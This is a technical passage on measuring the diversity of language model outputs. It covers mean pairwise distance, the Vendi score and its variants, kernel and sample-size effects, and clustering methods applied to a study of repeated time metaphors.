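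The **share of pairs above a similarity threshold** is easy to report, as in "43% of pairs are near-duplicates", but the choice of threshold can change which set looks more repetitive. In the last two rows of the table, the two-group set looks more repetitive at a threshold of 0.8, and the even set does at 0.4. The same cosine also means different things with different encoders, so even a popular threshold such as 0.8 needs checking against suitable reference texts.

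A similarity threshold can also be used to count different answers. *SD-E²* (2026), which trains models to try varied reasoning strategies, goes through the strategies in order and keeps each one only if its similarity to every strategy already kept is at or below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this procedure would keep two answers from the two-group set and eight from the even set. At 0.4, it would keep two from the two-group set and one from the even set. The count can also change with the order of the texts.

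A histogram of the pairwise similarities shows the whole distribution without requiring a threshold. The two-group set has one spike at 0 and another at 1, and the even set has a single spike at 0.43. In the earlier example, the 43 near-copies and seven other answers would produce a large peak at 0.9 and a smaller one at 0.5, while the fifty mild rewordings would produce one peak at 0.8. When there are many prompts, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles take less space than histograms and keep much of this information. It is best to compute them separately for each prompt, because pooling prompts with different typical similarities can create peaks that no single prompt has.

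Real histograms are rarely so clear. For 15 prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea of each answer. The median probability that a same-idea pair had a higher cosine similarity than a different-idea pair was only 0.727. With that much overlap, a histogram can have one broad hump even when the answers contain several distinct ideas.

### Why it remains the usual choice

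According to Su and colleagues, mean pairwise distance is the most common embedding-based diversity measure in language research, but they advise against it based on their own benchmark. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that it is also widely used to measure the diversity of generated images, recommendations and candidate molecules.

Mean pairwise distance takes little compute and allows comparisons between sets of different sizes, provided that no answer is paired with itself. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* used it to compare fifty answers from each model with about three human answers per prompt. The mean similarity was 0.857 for a model's own answers and 0.657 for answers by different people. Having few human answers makes each prompt's estimate noisier without biasing it. A pooled word-sequence ratio such as distinct-n falls as the number of answers grows, so it would have exaggerated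 the models' repetitiveness.

Mean pairwise distance is the expected distance between the answers two people receive when they independently send a model the same prompt. This makes it a suitable main statistic for studying whether users get similar answers, provided that the evaluator uses the same prompts and encoder for every model and accounts for length and failed outputs. It also works as a first screen for large changes between versions of a model.

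Mean pairwise distance alone is not enough for repeated sampling, where the value of fifty attempts depends on how many approaches they include. A model that alternates between two very different approaches can score as well as one that tries eight. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), a study of generating many ideas at once, uses mean pairwise distance as its primary measure but also reports nearest-neighbour distance to detect local redundancy. It then clusters the ideas and measures how evenly they fill the clusters.

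## Computing the Vendi score and other eigenvalue measures

The two sets of eight answers have the same mean pairwise distance, although one consists of two groups of identical answers and the other of eight different answers. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the first set and 5.29 for the second. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) defines the measure using the same table of similarities, but the score depends on the pattern of similarities as well as their average.

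### From a similarity matrix to an effective number

For a set of n answers, the calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every two answers and arrange the results in an n × n similarity matrix K, with ones on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the n eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n.
4. Compute their Shannon entropy, −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, counting 0 ln 0 as 0.
5. Take the exponential of the entropy.

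The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the category shares in the ordinary effective number.

Each embedding can be treated as an arrow of length one. The first eigenvalue is the largest fraction of the arrows' total squared length that any single direction captures. The second is the largest fraction that any direction perpendicular to the first captures, and so on. If nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth has an embedding perpendicular to theirs, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved the general rule that when answers are either identical or wholly dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the shares of the different answers. In that case the Vendi score is the familiar effective number, which is 1.38 for the nine-to-one split.

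One can also get the same nonzero eigenvalues from a d × d matrix, where d is the number of dimensions in each embedding. The entry in row i and column j is the average, over all the answers, of the embedding's ith number times its jth. For the three embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the diagonal entries are 0.667 and 0.333 and the other two are 0.32. The eigenvalues are 0.861 and 0.139, which give a Vendi score of 1.50. The 3 × 3 similarity matrix, divided by 3, has the same two eigenvalues and a zero.

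Friedman and Dieng recommend the d × d route for large sets because its computation time grows in proportion to n, while that of the n × n route grows with n cubed. For fifty answers embedded as 1,536 numbers each, the n × n matrix is smaller. The d × d matrix is a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the average. Most software subtracts the average by default, which produces a different statistic.

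### The two eight-answer sets

In the two-group set, each group has half the answers and the groups are perpendicular, so the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the score is 2.0.

In the even set, all n answers have the same cosine c with one another, so K/n has one eigenvalue of (1 + (n − 1)c)/n and n − 1 eigenvalues of (1 − c)/n. With eight answers and a cosine of 3/7, one eigenvalue is 0.5 and the other seven are 1/14. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 14 = 1.666, and its exponential is 5.29. The score is below 8 because the answers share a common direction, which accounts for half their squared length.

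For a given number of answers and a given mean cosine of zero or more, the Vendi score is highest when every pair of answers is equally similar. The mean cosine puts a lower limit on the largest eigenvalue, and the entropy is highest when the remaining eigenvalues are equal. Mean pairwise distance therefore limits the Vendi score, which is one reason the two statistics usually move together. Clustering within the set lowers the score below that limit. Karouzos and colleagues, who computed both statistics from the same similarity matrix, warn that agreement between them is expected and isn't independent confirmation.

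The Vendi score can also differ between sets of answers that have the same mean pairwise distance but combine features differently. Suppose answers vary in metaphor (river or thief) and tone (cheerful or bleak), and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. Four answers that cover all four combinations have a Vendi score of 2.83, while a set of two identical cheerful river answers and two identical bleak thief answers has a score of 2.0. Both sets have a mean pairwise distance of 0.667.

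### Four properties

Friedman and Dieng proved that the score has these properties:

- It is an effective number. It equals n when every similarity between different answers is 0, and 1 when every similarity is 1.
- Identical answers can be merged if their weights are added. A hundred answers with 90 copies of one and 10 of another score the same as two answers with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.
- If a set divides into groups with no similarity between them, the groups' sizes and their own scores determine the total. For five copies of one answer and five wholly different answers, the groups score 1 and 5. The total is 2 × √1 × √5 = 4.47, where 2 is the effective number of two equal groups.
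- The order of the answers makes no difference.

The Vendi score is not guaranteed to rise when a new answer replaces a repeated one. For the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), replacing the middle one with a copy of the first raises the mean pairwise distance but leaves the Vendi score at 1.89. Moving answers apart usually raises the score, but two answers with a cosine of −0.5 score 1.75, less than two answers with a cosine of 0.

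### Evidence from molecules, digits and captions

In the original paper's most persuasive test, Friedman and Dieng took 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators and measured similarity by shared structural features. Average dissimilarity, the usual statistic in that field, ranked a hidden Markov model third most diverse, at 0.871 in a range from 0.856 to 0.874. The Vendi score ranked it last, at 250.9, while the other seven scored between 475 and 537. When they examined 250 of its molecules, they found clusters of identical or nearly identical ones. These duplicates are visible without either statistic, so the Vendi score's ranking was clearly more accurate.

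A higher score does not always mean a closer match to real data. In the same benchmark, the real molecules scored 403.9, lower than seven of the eight generators.

Another test used images that each combine three handwritten digits, which makes 1,000 possible classes. Two image generators each produced all 1,000, so counting modes showed no collapse. Their Vendi scores were 866.6 and 746.7, against 943.7 for the original images. The generators' uneven use of the classes explains only part of the shortfall, because the effective numbers of classes computed from class shares alone were 948.7 and 921.0.

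The paper's main experiment on text compared captions for photographs. Each photograph had five captions by different people. A captioning model generated five more using either beam search, a decoding method that looks for the most probable sentences, or a variant that penalises similar captions. The human captions scored 4.88 out of 5, and the beam search captions scored about 3. Stronger penalties raised the score but lowered the captions' quality.

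This experiment measured similarity by overlap in word sequences, not by cosine similarity between embeddings. The score of 4.88 therefore indicates that the five people rarely used the same phrases. Because all five were describing the same picture, semantic embeddings would probably have produced a much lower score. The experiment supports the formula but doesn't show how well it works with embeddings of language model outputs.

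### Why the score is not a count of ideas

An encoder that gives unrelated texts a high cosine lowers the Vendi score. Take two unrelated answers that are equally common. If the encoder gives them a cosine of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the score is 2.0. For the same two answers, a cosine of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75, and a cosine of 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 1.22.

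The compression is more severe in larger sets. The next table illustrates this with scores for sixteen unrelated texts. The scores are calculated, not measured, by setting the cosine of every pair to an average that Parupudi measured between unrelated sentences.

| Encoder | Average cosine of unrelated texts | Vendi score of sixteen unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.016 | 16.0 |
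| BGE-large | 0.308 | 11.1 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 1.04 |

A score of 3.9 from sixteen answers could thus mean either that the answers have nothing in common or that they all express one idea. Sixteen wordings of the same idea also score 3.9 if the encoder gives each pair a cosine of 0.70. If the encoder also gives unrelated texts a cosine of 0, eight copies each of two unrelated answers score only 2.0, so a model that rewords one idea would outscore a model that alternates between two.

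Researchers often describe the Vendi score in terms that suggest it counts modes or ideas. Karouzos and colleagues call it an "effective number of modes", and *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) favors it over mean pairwise distance, saying that it indicates how many distinct ideas a set contains. That paper recomputed its scores with five encoders, and its conclusions about which generation methods do better held for all five. This supports the comparison between methods, but it does not show that any one score is a number of ideas. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) takes the safer approach of comparing systems only under the same encoder, computing one score per context and then averaging.

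Evaluators can make the score for a set of sixteen outputs easier to interpret by also reporting the scores for a set of sixteen paraphrases of one answer and a set of sixteen unrelated texts, all computed with the same encoder.

### Choosing the order

The Vendi score corresponds to the Hill number with q = 1. Pasarkar and Dieng extended it to other orders by replacing the category shares in the Hill numbers with eigenvalues:

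Vendi score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is the original score. At q = 0 the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and as q goes to infinity it approaches 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The score never rises as q increases. The last column of the table is for fifty answers, forty of them identical and the other ten unrelated to those or to each other.

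| Order q | Two-group set | Even set | Forty copies and ten unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6.65 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.29 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

A low order gives more weight to rare answers, but also to small differences in wording. Two differently worded answers almost never have the same embedding, so with fewer answers than embedding dimensions, order 0 counts the different wordings. Pasarkar and Dieng saw a similar trade-off in simulations of a small molecule. When they removed a rare shape that made up about 1% of the samples, the scores at orders 0.5 and 1 changed clearly, while those at very low and very high orders hardly changed.

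At the other extreme, the infinite-order score has the same blind spot as mean pairwise distance. In most sets of raw embeddings, the strongest direction is close to the average embedding, so 1/λ₁ is close to the effective number that Leinster's method derives from the mean similarity. Both values are 2 for each of the two eight-answer sets.

For image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates. Their evidence for the second recommendation is that, across 40 image models, those with high infinite-order scores tended to produce images close to their training data. They interpreted this correlation as a sign of large groups of duplicates, but a large group of duplicates increases λ₁ and so lowers the score. Many small groups around different training images might explain the correlation, but the correlation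 alone does not establish this.

For repeated answers to a prompt, order 1 is a reasonable default. Reporting order 2 as well shows how much the result depends on rare answers and minor rewordings.

### Order 2, or Rényi kernel entropy

The score of order 2 has its own name and literature. Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) is its logarithm, though many papers use the name for the score itself. *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024) calls the score a "mode count". No eigenvalues are needed to compute it:

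score of order 2 = 1 / (average squared similarity over all ordered pairs)

The average includes each answer paired with itself. In the two-group set, half of the 64 ordered pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have a similarity of 0, so the average squared similarity is 0.5 and the score is 2.0. In the even set, eight pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other 56 have a similarity of 3/7, so the average squared similarity is 0.286 and the score is 3.5.

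This score differs from Leinster's effective number with q = 2 only in squaring the similarities. Leinster's number is one divided by the average similarity, which gives 2 for both sets. Papers that report "order 2" without a formula may mean either measure.

Baseline similarity limits this score even more than it limits the score of order 1. The mean of the squared cosines is at least the square of their mean, so a set with a mean cosine of c cannot score above 1/c². If unrelated texts have a mean cosine of 0.70, any number of them would have a "mode count" of at most about 2.

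The choice of order can change the score by more than a factor of ten. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports a Vendi score of 885.7 and an order-2 score of 32.6 for images from the generator BigGAN. Both are effective numbers for the same images and kernel, and neither is the true number of kinds of image.

### Effective rank, participation ratio and determinant

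The Vendi score equals the effective rank of the similarity matrix K, as Friedman and Dieng point out. Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in signal processing in 2007, before the Vendi score existed. They defined it as the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, normalized to sum to 1. The two measures are equal because the singular values of a similarity matrix are its eigenvalues.

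Other studies apply the same formula to the singular values of the embedding matrix. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of K/n, and taking square roots makes unequal shares more equal, so the effective rank of the even set is 7.39 instead of 5.29. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this version on a matrix with one row for each token of a single response. The result measures how varied the model's internal states are within one answer, not how much separate answers differ.

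The participation ratio uses the order-2 formula on centred embeddings. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) gives the procedure: scale each embedding to length one, subtract the set's average embedding, and find the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix. Then:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Centering changes the results considerably. The two-group set has a participation ratio of 1, because the only direction left is the line between the two answers. The even set has a ratio of 7. But eight evenly spaced answers with pairwise cosines of 0.99 also have a ratio of 7, although they are almost identical and have a Vendi score of 1.07. The recipe paper warns that the ratio does not measure total variation or count distinct cuisines.

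This explains why the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected looked so varied on two statistics despite their high mean cosine. Of the twelve topics, they ranked second most diverse by effective rank and most diverse by participation ratio, even though they were the most repetitive.

Su and colleagues' taxonomy also includes the log-determinant. A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. Friedman and Dieng note that the determinant of a similarity matrix is 0 if even one item is an exact duplicate of another. A set of fifty answers with one repeat therefore scores the same as fifty copies of one answer, which makes the raw determinant unsuitable for measuring repetition.

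### Cosine or Gaussian kernel

Any similarity function can fill the matrix K if each answer's similarity to itself is 1 and K never has a negative eigenvalue. Cosine similarity meets both conditions, but yes-or-no judgements can produce negative eigenvalues. For example, if a judge considers answers A and B the same, and B and C the same, but A and C different, K has eigenvalues of 2.41, 1 and −0.41, and the entropy is undefined. Cosines recalibrated to match human ratings can also produce negative eigenvalues. Tiny negative values from rounding are harmless, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* sets them to zero.

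The main alternative to cosine is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), where x and y are two embeddings and σ is a bandwidth that the evaluator chooses. For embeddings of length one, this equals exp(−(1 − cos)/σ²). With a small σ, even slightly different texts have a similarity near zero. The table shows scores for the same sixteen answers, whose pairwise cosines are all 0.70, under different kernels.

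| Kernel | Similarity of each pair | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 11.2 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 0.0006 | 16.0 |

Changing the kernel bandwidth can move the Vendi score to almost any value between 1 and the number of answers. An evaluator can't reuse a bandwidth from another study, because the right value depends on the scale of the embeddings. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) used bandwidths of 0.6 for text, 4 for video and 30 or 35 for images, each with a different encoder.

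An evaluator who needs a Gaussian kernel should choose σ on separate reference texts and use the same value for every model. Setting σ from each model's own typical distance between answers would make a tightly clustered set score about the same as a spread-out one. For sentence encoders trained with cosine similarity, the cosine kernel avoids this problem.

### How the score grows with the sample

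The Vendi score tends to rise as the sample grows, even when the model stays the same. Farnia and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as independent samples are added. Entropy estimated from category counts has the same bias and is too low by roughly (r − 1)/2n for r categories and n samples. If a model uses twenty wholly different ideas equally often, fifty of its answers would have an effective number of about 16 rather than 20.

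The kernel determines how many samples the score needs before it stops growing. Ospanov and Farnia proved that with a cosine kernel, the score approaches its long-run value once the number of samples is on the order of d, the number of embedding dimensions. In their test on photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. It also settled quickly on paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries. With a Gaussian kernel, whose feature space is infinite-dimensional, the score was still rising at 20,000 samples, about the largest set for which the exact calculation is practical.

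The truncated Vendi score keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the total of the discarded ones equally among them. With t = 10,000, the score levelled off shortly after 10,000 samples. Nyström approximation, which works from a random subset of the similarity matrix, and the random-feature method of *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) both converge to the same value. The random-feature method's computation grows only linearly with the sample size. The Vendi score of order 2 needs no truncation, because with n samples its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any kernel.

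A typical study of language model outputs might have 16 answers per prompt, embedded in 768 or 1,536 dimensions, which is far fewer than the thousands of samples at which the score settles. With 16 answers, the score also can't exceed 16, however varied the model's outputs are. Even the guarantee proved for order 2 requires at least 26 samples at 95% confidence. The next table gives scores at different sample sizes for answers whose pairwise cosine similarities are all 0.70.

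| Answers | Vendi score | Vendi score divided by n | Order-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.85 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.24 | 1.92 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 11.8 | 0.02 | 2.04 |

Dividing the score by n, a common way of normalising it, overcorrects and makes larger samples look less diverse. The order-2 score changes much less with sample size. Leaving out each answer's comparison with itself removes nearly all of the remaining change and gives 2.04 at every size in this example.

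Averaging over 500 prompts gives a precise estimate of how varied sixteen answers are on average, but it doesn't remove the bias either. Comparing models on that average is legitimate, but it is not their long-run diversity, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives the same answer 80% of the time and a new, unrelated answer otherwise, while another divides its answers evenly among three unrelated ideas. The second model scores about 3 at any sample size. Ignoring sampling noise, the first scores 1.9 with 10 answers, 2.6 with 50 and 4.1 with 500.

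All the sets in a comparison therefore need the same number of answers, and plotting the score at several subsample sizes will show whether the ranking depends on that number. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* compares early and late messages in long simulations by drawing the same number of tokens from each phase 200 times and averaging the normalised scores. The score fell from 0.716 to 0.696, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.038 to −0.003. Without equal draws, a difference in the amount of text could easily have caused a change that small.

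### Separating the prompt from the model

A Vendi score computed over answers to many prompts mixes two kinds of variation, because the answers differ partly because the prompts do. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate them with a second similarity matrix. Let K_X hold the similarities between the answers and K_T those between the prompts that produced them, in the same order. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives a joint matrix K_XT, in which two answers count as similar only if their prompts are similar too. If H is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues after dividing the matrix by n, then:

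Conditional-Vendi = exp(H(K_XT) − H(K_T))

The ordinary Vendi score is the product of this number and Information-Vendi, which measures how strongly the answers depend on the prompts. The table shows two unrelated prompts with two answers each, where different letters stand for completely different answers.

| Answers to prompt 1 | Answers to prompt 2 | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
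|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | B, B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B | A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | C, D | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The model in the first row has collapsed on each prompt and the model in the second has not, but their ordinary scores are equal. This is the same confusion as with the two forests. The conditional score corresponds to alpha diversity, the diversity within a plot.

Jalali and colleagues tested the idea by generating pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts said only "an animal", adding more kinds raised both the ordinary and the conditional score. When the prompts named the animal, the ordinary score still rose, but the conditional score increased only slightly. This check is convincing because the researchers knew where the variety came from.

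The test of Conditional-Vendi on text is less informative. Llama 2 wrote 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures, and the score rose steadily from 45.4 at temperature 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3. The score was expected to rise with temperature, but nobody knows how much more diverse the stories became.

The method is attractive because it needs only one answer per prompt. It uses answers to similar prompts in place of repeated answers to the same prompt, so the prompt encoder matters as much as the answer encoder. If the prompt encoder treated all prompts as unrelated, a set with one answer per prompt would have a conditional score of exactly 1, whatever the answers.

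The method also needs very large samples. The joint matrix has an effective embedding dimension equal to the product of the two encoders' dimensions, or about 262,000 for two 512-dimensional encoders. The plain conditional score had not converged at 25,000 samples, although a truncated version and an order-2 version had converged by about 15,000. *Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2025) separates the two sources differently, by removing the prompt's influence from the embeddings before measuring diversity.

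Conditional-Vendi equals the geometric mean of the Vendi scores for each prompt when the prompts are completely dissimilar and have equal numbers of answers. An evaluator with sixteen answers to each of 500 such prompts can therefore compute 500 ordinary Vendi scores, average their logarithms and take the exponential, without a prompt encoder.

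## Counting clusters and reading two-dimensional plots

Many researchers count clusters because the Vendi score is not a count of ideas. They group the embeddings with a clustering algorithm, or plot them in two dimensions and look for clumps.

The best-known example is the time-metaphor figure by Jiang and colleagues. They embedded all 1,250 answers from 25 models, reduced each embedding to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), and plotted the results. River metaphors form a large group on the left, and weaver metaphors form a smaller one on the right. The paper originally described the answers as forming "just two primary clusters", but the figure's caption now refers to two visually prominent regions of the projection.

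Schaeffer and colleagues tested the original description on their own set of 750 answers from 15 newer models and on a set that Jiang's team shared with them, which has 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models. The shared set comes from the same project as the set behind the figure, and from nearly the same prompt, but the two sets are different.

### How clustering methods arrive at a number

The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 2, it divides any set of answers into two clusters, even if they are fifty rewordings of one idea.

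Evaluators often try several values of k and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. An answer's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An answer with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. The silhouette requires at least two clusters, so this procedure can never return k = 1, the correct value for a fully collapsed model.

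A different method links every pair of answers whose similarity exceeds a threshold and counts each connected group as a cluster. Suppose four embeddings lie in a plane at angles of 0, 25, 50 and 75 degrees. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.906, while the two at the ends have a similarity of 0.26. At a threshold of 0.90, each embedding links to the next, so all four form one cluster. At 0.91, none of them link, so there are four clusters. Requiring every pair within a cluster to exceed the threshold prevents such chains, but at 0.90 it gives two or three clusters here, depending on which pair the algorithm joins first.

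HDBSCAN is a density-based method that finds crowded regions separated by sparse ones. It links answers within a distance limit, then gradually lowers the limit so that groups break apart. A split creates new clusters only if both parts reach a minimum cluster size. Answers that split off in smaller groups become noise, and the algorithm keeps the clusters that persist longest. Another setting, the minimum number of samples, controls how many close neighbours an answer needs before it counts as part of a crowded region.

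Schaeffer and colleagues varied both settings on their twelve topics, with 750 answers per topic. The table gives the median number of clusters.

| Minimum cluster size | Minimum samples 1 | Minimum samples 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 | 10 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 8 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 | 3.5 |

For their main analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues ran HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15 and a minimum samples setting of 1, which gave between 6 and 17 clusters per topic. Fifteen answers are 2% of the 750 they pooled but would be 30% of one model's 50, so a setting from a pooled study doesn't carry over to a single model. Settings may not carry over between prompts either. On 34 of 50 other open-ended prompts, HDBSCAN found fewer than three clusters, found more than ten, or labeled more than half the answers as noise. They replaced those results with spectral clustering into five groups.

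By default, the standard HDBSCAN software also does not allow all answers to form a single cluster, so it can label every answer in a heavily collapsed set as noise. This may be why a minimum cluster size of 50 produced no clusters on 750-answer subsets of the shared data, where about nine answers in ten mention a river.

Even when HDBSCAN gives nearly the right number of clusters, their contents can be wrong. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) tested clustering methods on 288 speeches with 13 known topics. HDBSCAN found 11 clusters but discarded 41.7% of the speeches as noise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the known topics, HDBSCAN scored 0.104 and k-means with k = 13 scored 0.184. The speeches HDBSCAN kept formed purer clusters, which helps in finding clear examples of a topic but not in measuring how common each topic is.

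### Mixture models and spectral gaps

A mixture model describes the embeddings as a blend of K overlapping clouds. Schaeffer and colleagues used von Mises-Fisher distributions, which are round clouds on the surface of a sphere, each with its own central direction and tightness. They fitted models with K from 1 to 750 and chose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

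Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of answers, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Extra clusters always allow a closer fit, so the p ln n term penalises them. With 128 numbers per embedding, each extra cluster adds 127 parameters for its direction, one for its tightness and one for its share of the answers. For 750 answers, these 129 parameters add 129 × ln 750, or about 854, to the penalty. Unlike the silhouette, BIC can select a single cluster.

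The method selected between 22 and 41 clusters per topic with 128-dimensional embeddings, and between 20 and 52 with 256-dimensional ones. These counts are high partly because the method assumes that clusters are round. If the river answers form a long or irregular cloud, several round clusters fit it better than one. The exact number is also unstable. In a check on 650 of the time metaphors, solutions with 32, 66 and 67 clusters were within 1,200 BIC units of one another, less than the penalty for two clusters.

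Spectral methods start by linking each answer to its nearest neighbours, for example the closest twenty. They then compute a matrix called the graph Laplacian from these links. If the links form three separate groups, three of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. If a few links join the groups, the three smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and a gap separates them from the fourth. The number of eigenvalues below the largest gap, called the eigengap, gives the cluster count.

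The evaluator must choose the number of neighbours, and a higher number tends to merge groups by creating more links between them. On the shared time metaphors, the eigengap estimate was 4 clusters with 20 neighbours and 2 with 50. When the eigenvalues rise smoothly, several gaps may be almost equally large, so a small change in the data can alter the estimate. Across Schaeffer and colleagues' own topics, the estimate ranged from 4 to 23 clusters.

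### From cluster shares to an effective number

A cluster count gives a group of three answers as much weight as a group of three hundred. The effective number of clusters, computed from the entropy of the cluster shares, corrects for this. It is 1.65 for two clusters of 40 and 10 answers.

With HDBSCAN, the result also depends on how the evaluator handles noise, the answers that are not assigned to any cluster. For example, if fifty answers form clusters of 30, 10 and 5, the remaining 5 are noise.

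| Treatment of the five noise answers | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Exclude them | 2.3 |
| Count them as one extra cluster | 3.0 |
| Count each as its own cluster | 3.5 |

Excluding the noise points removes the rare answers, which are the ones that disappear in mode collapse. Grouping them into one cluster understates their variety, while counting each as a separate idea overstates it if some are unusual rewordings of a common answer. Reports should therefore give the share of noise points alongside the effective number of clusters.

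The effective number cannot correct a bad clustering. In the example with clusters of 40 and 10, an algorithm might split the large cluster into four groups of ten because the wording differs. The effective number would then rise from 1.65 to 5, although the model's answers are the same. Mode collapse produces dominant ideas, and splitting a dominant idea causes a much larger error than splitting a rare one.

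### Are there two clusters of time metaphors?

Schaeffer and colleagues applied the three methods to the time metaphors at their main settings. According to their appendix, they clustered only the first 128 numbers of each embedding (256 in some mixture models), although they describe this as clustering the full-dimensional embeddings. The encoders were trained so that these first numbers can be used as a shorter embedding. The last column gives results for random 15-model subsets of the shared data, matching the newer set in size.

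| | 15 newer models, 750 answers | 43 models, 2,150 answers | Subsets of the 43 models, 750 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 31 | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Spectral eigengap | 14 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

No method gave two clusters on either full set, except at some deliberately coarse settings, which gave exactly two on the shared set. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to coarser geometry in the older models' embeddings. When the sets were the same size, two of the three methods gave counts for the shared data that were compatible with two clusters. Since the count depends so much on the method, clustering alone doesn't refute the original description.

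Labels based on the text give a clearer result. Claude Fable 5, a language model, read the answers in batches and recorded every metaphor in each one. A separate instance of the same model then labelled 100 random answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The two instances agreed on whether a river was present for all 100 newer answers and 98 of the 100 older ones. The labelling is therefore consistent, although both instances could make the same mistake.

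A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer answers and 90.2% of the shared ones. In the shared set, the second most common metaphor was a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. Weaving appeared in 13.6% of the newer answers, but most of the answers that mentioned it listed several metaphors. Of the newer answers that gave only one metaphor, 3.9% used weaving. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. A coarser set of labels might merge "tide" and "ocean" into "river", but that would only make the dominant group larger.

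With a minimum cluster size of 15, HDBSCAN found 11 clusters in the newer answers, but only four metaphors appeared in at least 15 of the single-metaphor answers. Most of the clusters therefore probably split the river answers or group answers that list several metaphors. The river answers make 49 distinct points about time, such as that no moment can be kept, with an effective number of about 15. Whether these points count as different ideas depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

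Whether the answers form two clusters or one cluster with many rare alternatives affects how to increase diversity. If models could produce only river and weaver metaphors, changing the prompt would not help much. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, since the alternatives already appear under an ordinary prompt, a better prompt could make them more common. This argument applies to the pool as a whole, but an individual model may have few alternatives to draw on. Of the 37 metaphors in the newer answers, 26 appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors, and those answers came from five of the fifteen models.

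### What a PCA plot leaves out

PCA subtracts the average embedding from each answer's embedding and finds the direction in which the results vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction perpendicular to the first in which they vary most. A PCA plot shows each answer's position along these two directions.

In a PCA plot, the distance between two points is never greater than the distance between their embeddings, so two groups that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the full space. But two groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in a direction the plot does not show.

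Readers can judge how much a two-dimensional plot omits from the share of variance its two components explain. Across Schaeffer and colleagues' twelve topics and two encoders, the first two components explained 25% to 41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. For the shared time metaphors, the first two explained only 18% or 19%, depending on the encoder, and reaching 90% took 186 or 152 components. Jiang and colleagues did not report these figures for their plot.

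For the newer time metaphors embedded with text-embedding-3-small, the average cosine distance between two answers was about 0.30, and the plot captured 34.9% of the variance. The remaining 65.1% corresponds to a distance of about 0.20. If an answer's position in the dimensions left out of the plot is unrelated to its position in the plot, two answers plotted at the same point are typically still about 0.20 apart. A cluster that looks tight may therefore contain much of the set's variety.

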